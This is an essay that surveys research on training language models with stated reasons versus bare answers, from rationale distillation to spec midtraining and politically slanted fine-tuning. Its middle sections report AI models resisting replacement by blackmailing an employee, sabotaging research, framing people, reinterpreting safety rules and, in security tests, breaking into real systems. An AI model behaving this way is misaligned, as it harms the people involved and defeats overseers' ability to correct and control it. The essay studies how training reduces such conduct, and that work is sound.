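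Five years later, in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) used rationales written by Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM to train T5 models with as few as 220 million parameters. With an eighth of the e-SNLI examples, the 220-million-parameter model beat the same model trained on the full set with labels alone. On three other data sets, it needed 25%, 75% and 80% of the examples to beat label-only training on the full set. These figures are for examples, not tokens, and each example included a rationale from a far more capable model. Some of the gain may come from PaLM's knowledge, although rationales also helped when PaLM supplied the labels for both the models trained with rationales and those trained without them.

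### Where the reasons go

Hsieh and colleagues made the rationale a separate task. Each question appears twice in training, once with a marker for predicting the label and once with a marker for writing the rationale, and the loss is the label loss plus a weighted rationale loss. When the model is in use, it receives the label marker and writes no rationale. Most other studies put the rationale in the same target text as the label, before or after it.

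*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) compared those two placements with labels alone, using three small models and three sets of commonsense questions. Rationales before the label beat labels alone in all nine combinations, and rationales after the label did better still. On one of the sets, GPT-2 scored 63% with labels alone, 67% with rationales before the label, and 71% with rationales after it.

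Then they shuffled the words of each rationale. Accuracy fell to 35% when the shuffled rationale came before the label but barely changed (70%) when it came after. In the second position, a handful of key words worked as well as the full text. The words probably taught the model which concepts connect a question to its answer. A recent survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), holds that training on long reasoning makes a model internalize the causal structure of a problem, but that can't explain this result because shuffling removes the structure.

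In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help because of their content or only because they add text. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices, on a small model that judges whether a prompt to a chatbot is safe. Adding a one-sentence reason after the verdict raised balanced accuracy (the average of the scores on safe and unsafe prompts) from 78.7% to 82.7%, while adding a content-free sentence of the same length did not improve it.

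The gains were larger on data unlike the training set. Balanced accuracy on artificial jailbreak prompts rose from 56% to 69%, and false alarms on harmless prompts that look harmful fell from 66% to 29%. However, some of the four-point gain may have only made up for a poor learning rate, because Alderete and colleagues had not tuned the rate for this model. On its sister model, a better rate alone improved LoRA's result by 1.9 points. When they trained all the weights instead, including the reason added only 1.3 points on familiar data, a difference too small to distinguish from noise in the study.

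A study of a contested claim could use the shuffling test. It would train one model on "Yes" followed by the labour-cost argument, and another on "Yes" followed by the same words in random order. If both models learn the position and apply it to new questions equally well, the argument's reasoning contributed nothing.

### Good explanations, worse predictions

The dementia study by Su and colleagues is a clear warning about placing reasons before the answer. They trained two models on every combination of three target formats (the label alone, a free paragraph before the label, and numbered steps before the label), three amounts of data and four learning rates. They then sampled the output of each trained model in seven ways, so the 504 configurations come from only 72 training runs.

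Mean ROC-AUC was 0.734 for labels alone, 0.604 for the free paragraph and 0.592 for the steps. Even after tuning, the best configuration with rationales reached only 0.698, below the median of 0.755 for labels alone. Increasing the training set from about 1,500 examples to 15,300 raised ROC-AUC by 0.065 with labels alone, by 0.030 with the paragraph and by almost nothing with the steps.

Bad rationales probably don't explain this result, because the clinical expert found them medically accurate, with no invented symptoms or diagnoses. Su and colleagues also put five worked examples with rationales of the same kind into the prompt of untrained models, and mean ROC-AUC rose from 0.563 to 0.648. They take this as proof that the rationales carry real information, but the comparison prompt contained no examples, so the gain may have come from the five patient histories and their outcomes. Their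 claim is still plausible, because *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that swapping explanations between the examples in a prompt usually lowers accuracy, though sometimes only a little.

They attribute the problem to a conflict between giving a plausible explanation and distinguishing between cases. A good explanation of why someone developed dementia mentions smoking, high blood lipids and a weak test score. But many people who never develop dementia have the same entries in their records, so a model can learn to write the explanation perfectly without learning what separates the two groups.

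The errors fit this. The best model trained on labels alone tended to give its highest risk scores to people with specific entries in their records, such as delirium and Parkinson's disease. The best model trained on free paragraphs kept some of these but also gave high scores to people with corneal disorders, lung disease and duodenal ulcers, which are signs of poor health in general. On 853 test records, it raised 86 false alarms, compared with 26 for the model trained on labels alone. It also missed some real cases because the record contained no explicit dementia code.

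As the first section described, however, the same rationales did no harm when they came after the label. Learning to write them is therefore harmless in itself, and the damage comes when the model has to derive its answer from them. *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) shows how strongly written reasoning can influence a model's answer. When five models received the same reasoning for a medical calculation, with any stated answer removed, agreement between them rose from 25% to as much as 66%, including some agreement on the same wrong answer.

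The way rationales are generated also affects the results of training on them. In the 2026 paper *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, one model wrote reasoning for the same problems twice, once without the answer and once with the answer shown and a request to reach it. Both sets went through the same correctness filter and were matched in volume and length. Models trained on the second set performed much worse, mainly because of the instruction to argue toward the answer rather than the model's having seen it. They also learned to state the answer early.

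Developers who want arguments for a contested position normally instruct the model to argue for it. They could instead have the model reason about a yes-or-no question, for example on the minimum wage, without assigning it a side, and keep only the texts that end in "yes". The model would then at least have reached the position without being told to.

### Familiar tasks and new ones

Language-understanding tasks, such as sorting articles by topic or identifying which side a text takes, rarely need a chain of steps. Shi, Bian and colleagues studied these tasks in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025). They collected 34 Chinese data sets, had a large model write about 250,000 rationales, and trained Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models in five ways. The table gives average scores on five tasks that the models had trained on.

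| Training | 0.5B model | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rationale before the label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Rationale after the label | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Separate tasks, all tokens weighted equally | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Separate tasks, labels and rationales weighted equally | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Only the last method beat training on labels alone. It averages the loss on the labels and the loss on the rationales separately, then adds the two averages, so that long rationales can't outweigh the labels. Shi and colleagues conclude that this outweighing is the main problem. It can't be the full explanation, because the reasons in the prompt-safety study ran to about 34 tokens after a one-word verdict and still helped. The two studies differ in tasks, languages and model sizes, and it's hard to say which difference explains the disagreement.

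Shi and colleagues examined errors the model made when it wrote its reasons first, and found that most were misreadings of the text and few were failures of logic. Reasoning made the model comment on the whole passage when one phrase would have settled the question, and each comment was another chance to misread something.

Shi and colleagues also trained models on every task except one and tested them on the one left out. The 7B model's score on stance detection was 71.5 before any training, 87.0 after training on the other tasks' labels, and 89.4 after training on their labels and rationales. Adding rationales improved the 7B model's scores by 0.5 to 2.4 points over labels alone, in a single run per setting. The 0.5B model gained more, up to 14 points. But they tried only the method that had worked best on familiar tasks, so the result doesn't show that rationale training can help on new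 tasks when it fails on familiar ones.

That last detail seems to conflict with *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), where stronger models learned transferable procedures from long reasoning and weaker ones mostly copied its wordiness. The results probably differ because the models in that paper had to write out their reasoning when tested, while Shi's models answered directly. A small model may well learn from rationales that it is too weak to write itself.

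### When reasons should help

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained Llama 2 7B with and without rationales before the answer on 18 tasks. Adding rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the tasks but raised it by more than 40 points on all four mathematics sets. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, found a similar pattern for prompting. They reviewed over 100 papers and tested 14 models, and found that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and logic. On a broad exam-style test, it made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

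Multiplication shows why we would expect this. Two-digit numbers form 8,100 ordered pairs, and a model trained on bare answers must either learn thousands of products separately or discover a method by itself. Written steps turn 17 × 24 into 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408. Each step is easy to predict from the text before it, and the same small steps come up in thousands of other problems. The model therefore learns steps from the rationale that it can reuse, and the answer follows from those steps.

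Suppose the answer to a question rests on 17 independent clues, about as many as the average dementia record has entries, and each clue points to the right answer 60% of the time (an invented figure). Going with the majority of all 17 gives the right answer 80% of the time. A short explanation has room for perhaps three clues, and the majority of three is right only 65% of the time, so a model that answers from its explanation loses half its advantage over guessing.

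The problem is worse if the writer of the explanation already knows the answer and picks the three clues that support it. In 99% of such cases, at least three of the 17 clues point to the wrong answer, so the writer could nearly always explain that answer just as convincingly. Reading thousands of these explanations teaches a model what a convincing one looks like, but not which answer to argue for.

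Other results only partly fit this account:

- On chess puzzles, where one can work out the answer move by move, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports better first attempts from training on the moves alone. The reasoning traces were synthetic, and the moves made up a small share of the tokens.
- On detecting harmful combinations of image and text, *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) reports that labels alone won on three of four data sets, and that the other model had learned a template for explanations. This is what the account predicts.
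- On judging whether an image is persuasive, which looks like a matter of many weak cues, *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports that training with reasoning matched or beat training on labels for all four models.
- On detecting political polarization in text, *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) reports a small win for labels on a 7B model and a small win for reasoning on a larger one.

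Model size seems to explain some of this. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, had one teacher model answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, then trained students of five sizes on each set of answers. With general training data, training on reasoning lowered the 0.5B student's score on general multiple-choice questions by 6 points and raised the 14B student's by 8. Overall, students trained on reasoning did better in 28 of 40 comparisons. But the reasoning traces are 5 to 20 times longer than plain answers, and for the same training compute, a larger student trained on plain answers usually matched or beat a smaller one trained on reasoning.

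Reasoning may still help when cues are weak. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model trained only on answers picked the more successful of two research ideas 63% of the time. A model trained first on synthetic reasoning and then with reinforcement learning was right 56% of the time, compared with 66% for one trained with reinforcement learning but without those examples. The lower score may come more from copying someone else's explanations than from reasoning itself.

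### Which kind of question a contested claim resembles

Whether the minimum-wage prediction is true is a weak-cue question. An economist who wanted to answer it would look at dozens of studies from different places, each with its own flaws and each giving weak evidence one way or the other. When an advocate writes up the prediction, it looks like a computation in which the wage goes above what the work brings in, so the employer cuts the job. There are three good points for either side, and the argued answer in the first section used the ones for "yes".

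The argument in that answer applies almost as well to a rise of ten cents as to one of eight dollars, and to a town with one big employer as to a city with hundreds. A model that has learned to write that argument first will therefore tend to reach "yes" every time. That's fine if the developer only wants the one position repeated, but if the model is supposed to advise on real proposals, it's the same failure that produced 86 false alarms.

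Claims about values involve both applying a principle and defending it. Suppose the training text gives the principle that full-time pay must cover the local cost of living. To judge whether a given job violates it, the model can look up the pay and the cost of rent and food, then compare them. Reasons should help here as they do with multiplication, because the model can reuse the comparison for jobs and cities that never appeared in training. People defend the principle itself with intuitions about particular cases, worries about side effects and appeals to fairness, which they weigh against others that point the opposite way. These arguments seem more like the dementia rationales, except that no outcome five years later will show who was right.

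Most policy positions mix fact and value. The rule "Oppose any rise that would eliminate more than 2% of the affected jobs" is easy to apply once someone supplies the estimate, but making the estimate is a weak-cue problem. On this account, a developer would do best to train the model on the rule with the reasoning written out, and to train its estimates on actual outcomes where they exist, with any explanation placed after the number.

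The medical case in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) suggests that it is risky to judge training by the quality of the model's arguments when there is no answer key. Training on another model's reasoning improved the answers, but among 784 questions that the model got right both before and after, the share of faulty steps rose from 22% to 38%. If reasons can get worse while answers get better, answers can presumably also get worse while reasons get better, and on a contested claim a developer could check only the reasons.

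## How stated reasons affect what a model generalizes

Nobody can write a training example for every question a model will meet, so a developer who trains a position also cares about what the model does with questions outside the training set. The main argument for including reasons concerns those questions, and it has four premises:

1. Any set of conclusions fits many different principles.
2. Training on the conclusions alone leaves open which principle the model learns.
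3. A stated reason picks out one principle.
4. The model then decides new cases by that reason.

Philosophers call the problem in the first premise underdetermination. Suppose a developer trains a model to say no to two proposals, doubling the minimum wage and capping rents. At least three principles imply both answers but imply different answers to other proposals.

| Principle | Double the minimum wage? | Cap rents? | Ban contracts that stop staff from joining a rival? | Set a maximum wage for nurses? |
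|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price controls do more harm than good | No | No | No objection | No |
| The state should stay out of private contracts | No | No | No | No |
| Policy should favour employers and landlords | No | No | No | Yes |

More training on the first two questions can't separate these principles. Bayes' rule, which gives the odds between two principles A and B after a learner has seen some answers, shows why:

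$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{answers})}{P(B \mid \text{answers})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{answers} \mid A)}{P(\text{answers} \mid B)}$$

If A and B predict the training answers equally well, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however often the developer repeats the answers. An ideal learner then has to choose between A and B using its prior beliefs or something else in the training text, such as a reason. Language models don't compute this formula, but it is a useful guide to what an ideal learner could learn from the data.

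### What a model falls back on without a reason

The second premise is true of the data but misleading about the model, because a pretrained model already has strong leanings. It will pick up some principle, and the developer may not like it. For example, training on Graham and colleagues' economics answers also shifted the model's politics on other topics.

Anthropic ran into this problem with its model Claude 4. In a test of agentic misalignment, the model worked as a company's email agent, learned from the emails that the company would replace it, and sometimes tried to prevent this by harmful means, such as blackmailing an employee over an affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this behaviour to a gap in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the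 prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories tend to. In support of this, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, not written with blackmail in mind, also significantly lowered the rate of misbehaviour.

A model can also learn a cruder principle than intended. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes training Gemini 3 Flash on chats written to teach it to ask for clarification when a request was vague. Each chat was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?" The researchers concluded that too many examples of the form "if X then Y" teach a model to do Y always. A data set in which every answer opposes a minimum-wage rise has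 this form.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four base models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude, and measured how each model's behaviour changed on 66 values. The similarity between two values' written descriptions hardly predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05). The similarity between the model's activations when it acted on each value was a much better predictor (0.45). The experiment did not vary whether the training data gave reasons, but it suggests that developers will often be wrong if they rely on the descriptions of values to predict how training on one will affect others.

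Training without explanations can still generalize well. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains the training did not cover.

### The same preferences with different reasons

If a stated reason picks out a principle, then two models that learn the same conclusions with different reasons should diverge on new questions. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested this with cheese. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and a spec is a document describing how a model should behave. Their method generates many synthetic documents that discuss the spec and trains the model on them before it sees any examples of the behaviour. (*Alignment midtraining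 for animals* (2026) applies a similar method to compassion for animals.)

The researchers wrote two specs for the same set of preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, the other to a liking for American things. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about one spec, then fine-tuned both on the same chats about cheese. The model trained on the affordability spec then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the model trained on the American spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly.

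There are two ways to get this result, though. The documents might change what the model learns from the cheese chats, as the argument requires, or documents full of pro-American values might simply make a model more pro-American. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated the two by training six models with and without the documents and with and without the cheese chats. They then computed, for each value:

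$$T(\text{documents, chats}) - T(\text{chats only}) - T(\text{documents only}) + T(\text{neither})$$

T measures how strongly the model shows the value. The sum is zero if the documents and the chats have separate effects that add together, and it should be positive if the documents change what the model learns from the chats, as the argument implies.

Of the twelve results, one for each of two values in six models, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama scored 0.16 for the American value and −0.04 for affordability, while Mistral's Nemo scored 0.01 and 0.20. In three of the six models, the copy trained on the American documents was more pro-American without the cheese chats than with them. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the data and ran each condition once, whereas Li and colleagues averaged over four runs. On this evidence,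 a stated reason can steer what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but the effect is small and depends on the model and the value.

Before these experiments, *Tell, Don't Show* (2023) considered how a model would write a weather report for 2050 after training on reports up to 2023 and general statements about climate change. The statements systematically changed the predictions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 models, and word overlap between prompt and statement could not explain the change.

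The stated purpose of a request can affect what a model generalizes from the same response. In a 2025 study of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained security holes the user was not told about. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions. In the control, the replies contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Training on this version did not make the model harmful or hostile on unrelated questions.

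The trained tokens were the same in both runs, and the reason appeared only in the user's message, so a reason can change what a model generalizes even when the model never learns to write it. This reason changed what the act was, from sabotaging a user to helping a teacher. The cheese documents gave the model's motive for preferring cream cheese. An argument for a contested claim, such as the claim that a higher minimum wage reduces employment, instead gives evidence that the claim is true. No experiment here shows that models treat evidence for a claim as they treat a motive for an act.

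### Whether the reason decides new cases

Li and colleagues also tried their method on agentic misalignment. In their spec, they argued that fear of termination can distort an AI's judgement and that an AI often knows too little to be sure that good ends justify bad means. They also drew on Buddhist philosophy to argue that an AI can accept its own impermanence. They trained the models on documents about the spec, then on simple one-question chats. In the test, the models had to read a long series of emails and discover for themselves that they could misbehave.

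For one baseline, Li and colleagues used only the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason in writing about the relevant policies before it answers. The table gives average rates of misaligned behaviour.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written reasoning (deliberative alignment) | 48% | 14% |
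| Documents about the spec, then chats | 5% | 7% |

These effects are large, and Baines and colleagues got similar figures when they retested the released models (3% and 11% in the last row). But the table does not compare training with reasons to training without them, because the deliberative baseline's chats also contain reasoning. The last row adds a whole training stage, with 41 million tokens about the rules as well as the reasons for them.

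Training on the documents also reduced the number of example chats needed for similar performance by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and on whether the chats contained written reasoning. With up to 80,000 chats that contained reasoning, however, Qwen3 reached almost zero misalignment without the documents.

To test how firmly such training holds, Baines and colleagues replaced some of the chats with ones that went against the spec. Replacing 2% of the chats raised misalignment in Qwen2.5 from 6% to 31%. The documents offered some protection, since the rate would have been 65% without them. Replacing 20% raised the rate to 67%, about the same as before any alignment training.

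Their main experiment used an invented world so that the models would have fewer existing associations. The model played a clerk who assigned crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a Charter, which gives priority to the qualified crews that have had the least work and does not mention cost. Another set described clerks who maximise profit. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments for which the Charter and profit gave the same answer.

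When the two motives later pointed to different crews, the Charter model followed the Charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time. So the documents determined which motive each model followed after training on ambiguous assignments. The researchers then replaced just 164 of the assignments with ones in which the motives disagreed and the clerk acted on the motive opposite to the one in the documents. After this change, the Charter model followed the Charter 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time.

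Bayes' rule makes this less surprising than Baines and colleagues find it. Suppose the documents leave a model with odds of 99 to 1 that the clerk follows the Charter rather than seeking profit, and each conflicting assignment is 19 times as likely to come from a profit-seeking clerk as from a Charter-following one. After two such assignments, the odds are 361 to 99 in favour of profit. The other 8,028 assignments fit both motives and don't change the odds. The conflicting assignments, two percent of the examples, were therefore the only evidence in the examples about the clerk's motive, and all of them favoured profit.

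A reason stated in the documents seems to influence how a model generalizes when the examples are ambiguous, but clear examples override it. For the developer who opposes rent caps and minimum wages, a few hundred answers about nurses' pay and employment contracts might teach the model the intended principle better than any amount of explanation. Such answers are easy to write once someone has thought of the questions, so the argument for stating reasons is strongest for cases that nobody has thought of.

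The results are weaker for clauses missing from the fine-tuning examples. The Charter has seven clauses that can decide an assignment. When all seven appeared in the documents but only five in the fine-tuning examples, one model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on the documents. For a second model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains were even smaller when the documents gave general descriptions of those two clauses instead of worked examples.

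In another test, the documents described an invented programming language. Fine-tuning the largest model on code that used four of the language's rules lowered the rate at which the model followed four other rules from 75% to 50%.

These tests are about stated rules more than stated reasons. The instructions for writing the Charter documents gave the clerks a single motive, to apply the Charter exactly, and did not justify any clause. A model that has only learned to obey the Charter has to remember that a crew with fewer voyages this year should go first, which it could have worked out if it had learned to share work fairly.

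A model can also state a reason without acting on it. After the 164 conflicting assignments, the Charter model still endorsed the Charter in conversation about as often as before. When the researchers used reinforcement learning in place of supervised examples and let another model reason in writing, that model often mentioned the Charter, sometimes quoting phrases that had appeared only in the documents, and then chose the more profitable crew. Similarly, Google DeepMind's early document-trained models could list the traits they were supposed to have but did not reliably show them in conversation. In the final version, chats demonstrating the traits helped on all four alignment tests, while the documents helped on most.

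The least encouraging result comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents that show an AI choosing to behave well and explain why it avoided the alternative. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which the AI behaves badly. After further training on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, the two copies scored about the same on most realistic chat tests and, on average, on tests of agents. In chats, both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set, and on one benchmark the copy trained on bad behaviour did best.

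If documents with opposite choices and opposite reasons have the same effect, the effect probably comes from their topic. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have made alignment more salient to the model. However, this experiment had no chats demonstrating good behaviour, so there were no ambiguous examples for the reasons to clarify. Kutasov and colleagues did find that the benefits of documents survived reinforcement learning, but they rewarded harmless behaviour in that stage, while OpenAI rewarded correct answers.

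### Examples of right action and examples with ethical reasoning

*Teaching Claude Why* contains the most quoted evidence that reasons matter more than actions. Kutasov and colleagues started from Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time on average in tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical shortcut to it, then fine-tuned on about 10,000 of the model's responses in which it did not take the shortcut. Every example showed the right action in a situation very like the tests, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%.

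Next they generated responses with extra instructions in the system prompt, removed the instructions, applied the same filter and trained on what was left. These responses included more active reasoning about the model's ethics and values. With the best instructions, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and then to about 1% when they scaled that data set up to 85 million tokens. Cutting every set to 8,000 examples gave similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

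It may not come from the reasoning either. The best instructions described an AI that thinks carefully about its role, admits uncertainty, operates openly within society's rules, is "deeply opposed to deception" and leaves final decisions to humans. An AI with that description will reason more about ethics, but will also sound more cautious, defer more and care more about rules. The trained model could have picked up any of these. The original examples also gave reasons. In one that Kutasov and colleagues print, the AI lists its goals, weighs them and declines to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity and might create unpredictable risks. The drop from 15% to 3% is therefore the difference between training on some reasoning and training on more reasoning in a different voice, backed by different values.

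A cleaner test would be to delete the ethical reasoning from the training responses behind the 3% figure, while keeping the action, the tone and any expressions of deference. If a model trained on the shortened responses still misbehaved only 3% of the time, the reasoning would have contributed nothing to that result. Kutasov and colleagues don't report such a test.

A much smaller data set that looked nothing like the test produced the same improvement. It consisted of 3 million tokens of chats in which the user has the dilemma and the AI gives advice. In one, a security engineer for a power grid wants to let automated defences disconnect more of the network without human approval, because recent attacks have moved faster than the staff can respond. Claude declines to name a threshold. It suggests finding out why an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, and proposes a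 tiered system that automates only the easily reversible measures.

To make the chats, Claude wrote scenarios based on sections of its constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave. It then drafted and revised the user's prompt, and answered it under instructions that encouraged answers in line with the constitution. Finally, it reread the whole chat alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section as well as possible. Skipping the prompt revision made no clear difference (misbehaviour was 2%), but skipping the final rewrite raised misbehaviour to 19%, close to the original 22%.

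This ablation (removing one step to see what it contributed) shows that the content of the advice mattered a great deal, but it didn't compare answers that gave reasons with answers that gave none. It therefore doesn't prove that the reasons caused the improvement, as is sometimes claimed. Training on answers that skipped the rewrite achieved almost nothing, yet those answers presumably gave plenty of reasons too, since they were also advice on hard ethical problems, written under instructions to follow the constitution. The rewrite changed which considerations the advice raised, how it weighed them and what it recommended, all at once.

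The model trained on the advice data showed the least misaligned behaviour overall of the experimental models in a broad automated audit, a clear advantage over training on data that resembled the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. The advice data's difference from the test could explain its advantage just as well as the reasons it contains. Training on advice about many kinds of dilemma makes a model less likely to learn a narrow habit such as "don't blackmail people in emails".

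Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories that explain why an AI character acts as it does. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But the trained models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. The equivalent for a political position would be a model that can explain the developer's view well but doesn't give it as its own.

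### Explanations or more rules

Developers who write documents to guide training have to choose between explaining their reasons and laying down rules. Claude's constitution mostly explains. Li and colleagues describe the hypothesis behind this approach, which is that a model can work out what to do in a situation a rule doesn't cover only if it understands why the rule exists. Unexplained rules may also teach a model things its developers didn't intend. The constitution's example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever someone brings up an emotional topic. A model that has to follow this rule even when doing so doesn't help the person might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person.

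OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules. The case for rules is that many specific ones cover more situations and leave less to interpretation, whereas values may be too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also calls for a clear public framework for how models should behave. Rules suit that purpose because it is easier for outsiders to check an answer against a rule than against good judgement. Both companies combine rules and values. The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, and the Model Spec explains many of its rules.

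Li and colleagues tested the two hypotheses with more controls than most experiments in this area. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first had only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third added more detailed subrules to match the second in length. They generated the same number of tokens of documents and chats from each spec and trained both Qwen models on them.

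Both additions lowered misalignment compared with the bare rules. Subrules helped too, so the experiment doesn't support the view that a model needs to know *why* in order to generalize. Explanations had a clearer advantage on one specific failure, in which the model reinterprets its own safety policies to justify something harmful:

| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
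| Five rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

The table of economic policies at the start of this section suggests why both additions work. A subrule adds the answer for another policy (a column), such as opposing a maximum wage for nurses. An explanation states the principle behind the answers (a row). Either one rules out some of the principles that fit the original answers, but an explanation also covers the policies that no subrule mentions, provided that the model applies it. An explanation also makes a rule harder to twist, because a reading that defeats the rule's purpose no longer fits the text.

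Stating a general principle has a drawback when the position is contested. A developer who wants a model to oppose a minimum-wage rise, and explains that price controls do more harm than good, has also taken a side on rents, nurses' pay and drug prices. Subrules would let the developer decide each of those questions separately. The five rules in the experiment also dealt with matters such as an AI's self-preservation. Pretraining data contains few respectable arguments for blackmail, but it contains hundreds of good arguments for raising the minimum wage, and a model could use any of them to reinterpret what its developer wrote.

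Experience with deployed models gives some reason for caution about both approaches. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. In July 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests run with their cyber safeguards deliberately switched off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two remaining alignment problems behind such incidents: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning is much the same failure that explanations nearly eliminated in the Qwen models. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour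 only in narrow contexts.

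## Fine-tuning on political, moral and philosophical positions

Unlike most of the training described so far, the economics answers put a model on one side of an ordinary political dispute, and they also shifted its lean on other subjects. Graham and colleagues used 200 questions, all about economics. They then had an AI judge score each fine-tuned GPT-4.1 for political lean on subjects outside its training, with negative numbers for a move to the right of the original model. The right-leaning model moved by −0.28 on criminal justice, −0.32 on the environment and −0.14 on cultural taste. The left-leaning model moved by +0.19, +0.18 and +0.21 on the same subjects.

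Data that looked less political had a similar effect. Training on 62 slanted answers about business matters such as pricing and portfolio allocation produced about three quarters of the average shift. Fifty answers in the voice of a diversity-minded HR consultant moved the model left about nine tenths as far as the left-leaning economics answers did. The economics answers moved Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, by only −0.04 and +0.09 on average, compared with −0.19 and +0.17 for GPT-4.1.

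### How much argument the answers contain

The published samples contain plenty of arguments. One question is what determines the best tax base for raising revenue. The right-leaning answer starts from the standard that taxes should distort the economy as little as possible and be simple to enforce. It gives three reasons for taxing capital lightly: investors respond strongly to taxes, high rates can lower revenue, and countries compete for mobile capital. Its conclusion is mostly implicit, so readers have to infer it from the reasons. The left-leaning answer adds fair distribution to the standard. Its reasons are that wealth is concentrated at the top, that recent reforms have taxed it without mass avoidance, and that better enforcement pays for itself.

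Every version of the economics data includes reasons, so this is training on arguments. But Graham and colleagues varied the tone, and they also trained models on musical taste, where some of the answers give almost no reasons. They asked every model eight open questions, such as "What do you think about immigrants?", 20 times each and counted the answers that a judge called extreme.

| Training answers | Reasons given | Extreme answers |
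|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | – | 0% |
| Right-leaning economics, academic tone | several per answer | 28% |
| Right-leaning economics, assistant tone | the same ones | 2% |
| Tastes of a conservative country-music fan | a passing remark at most | 51% |
| Views of a classical-music snob | long arguments about taste | 7% |

The two economics rows have the same content and differ only in tone, so the reasons given can't explain the gap between them. The music rows fit even less well with the idea that arguments cause the spread. Asked to choose between country and hip-hop, the country fan answers "Country every time" and adds that its stories and melodies feel real, which implies nothing about immigration. The snob argues at length that good taste exists and that people can cultivate it, yet the model trained on the snob's answers moved far less than the one trained on the country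 fan's.

These comparisons are rough because the margins are wide with only eight questions (23% to 80% for the country fan), and because the fan's answers are more personal and more recognisably partisan than the snob's. They do show that a model can pick up extreme views on unrelated subjects from training text that argues for almost nothing.

### Bare claims about consciousness and sport

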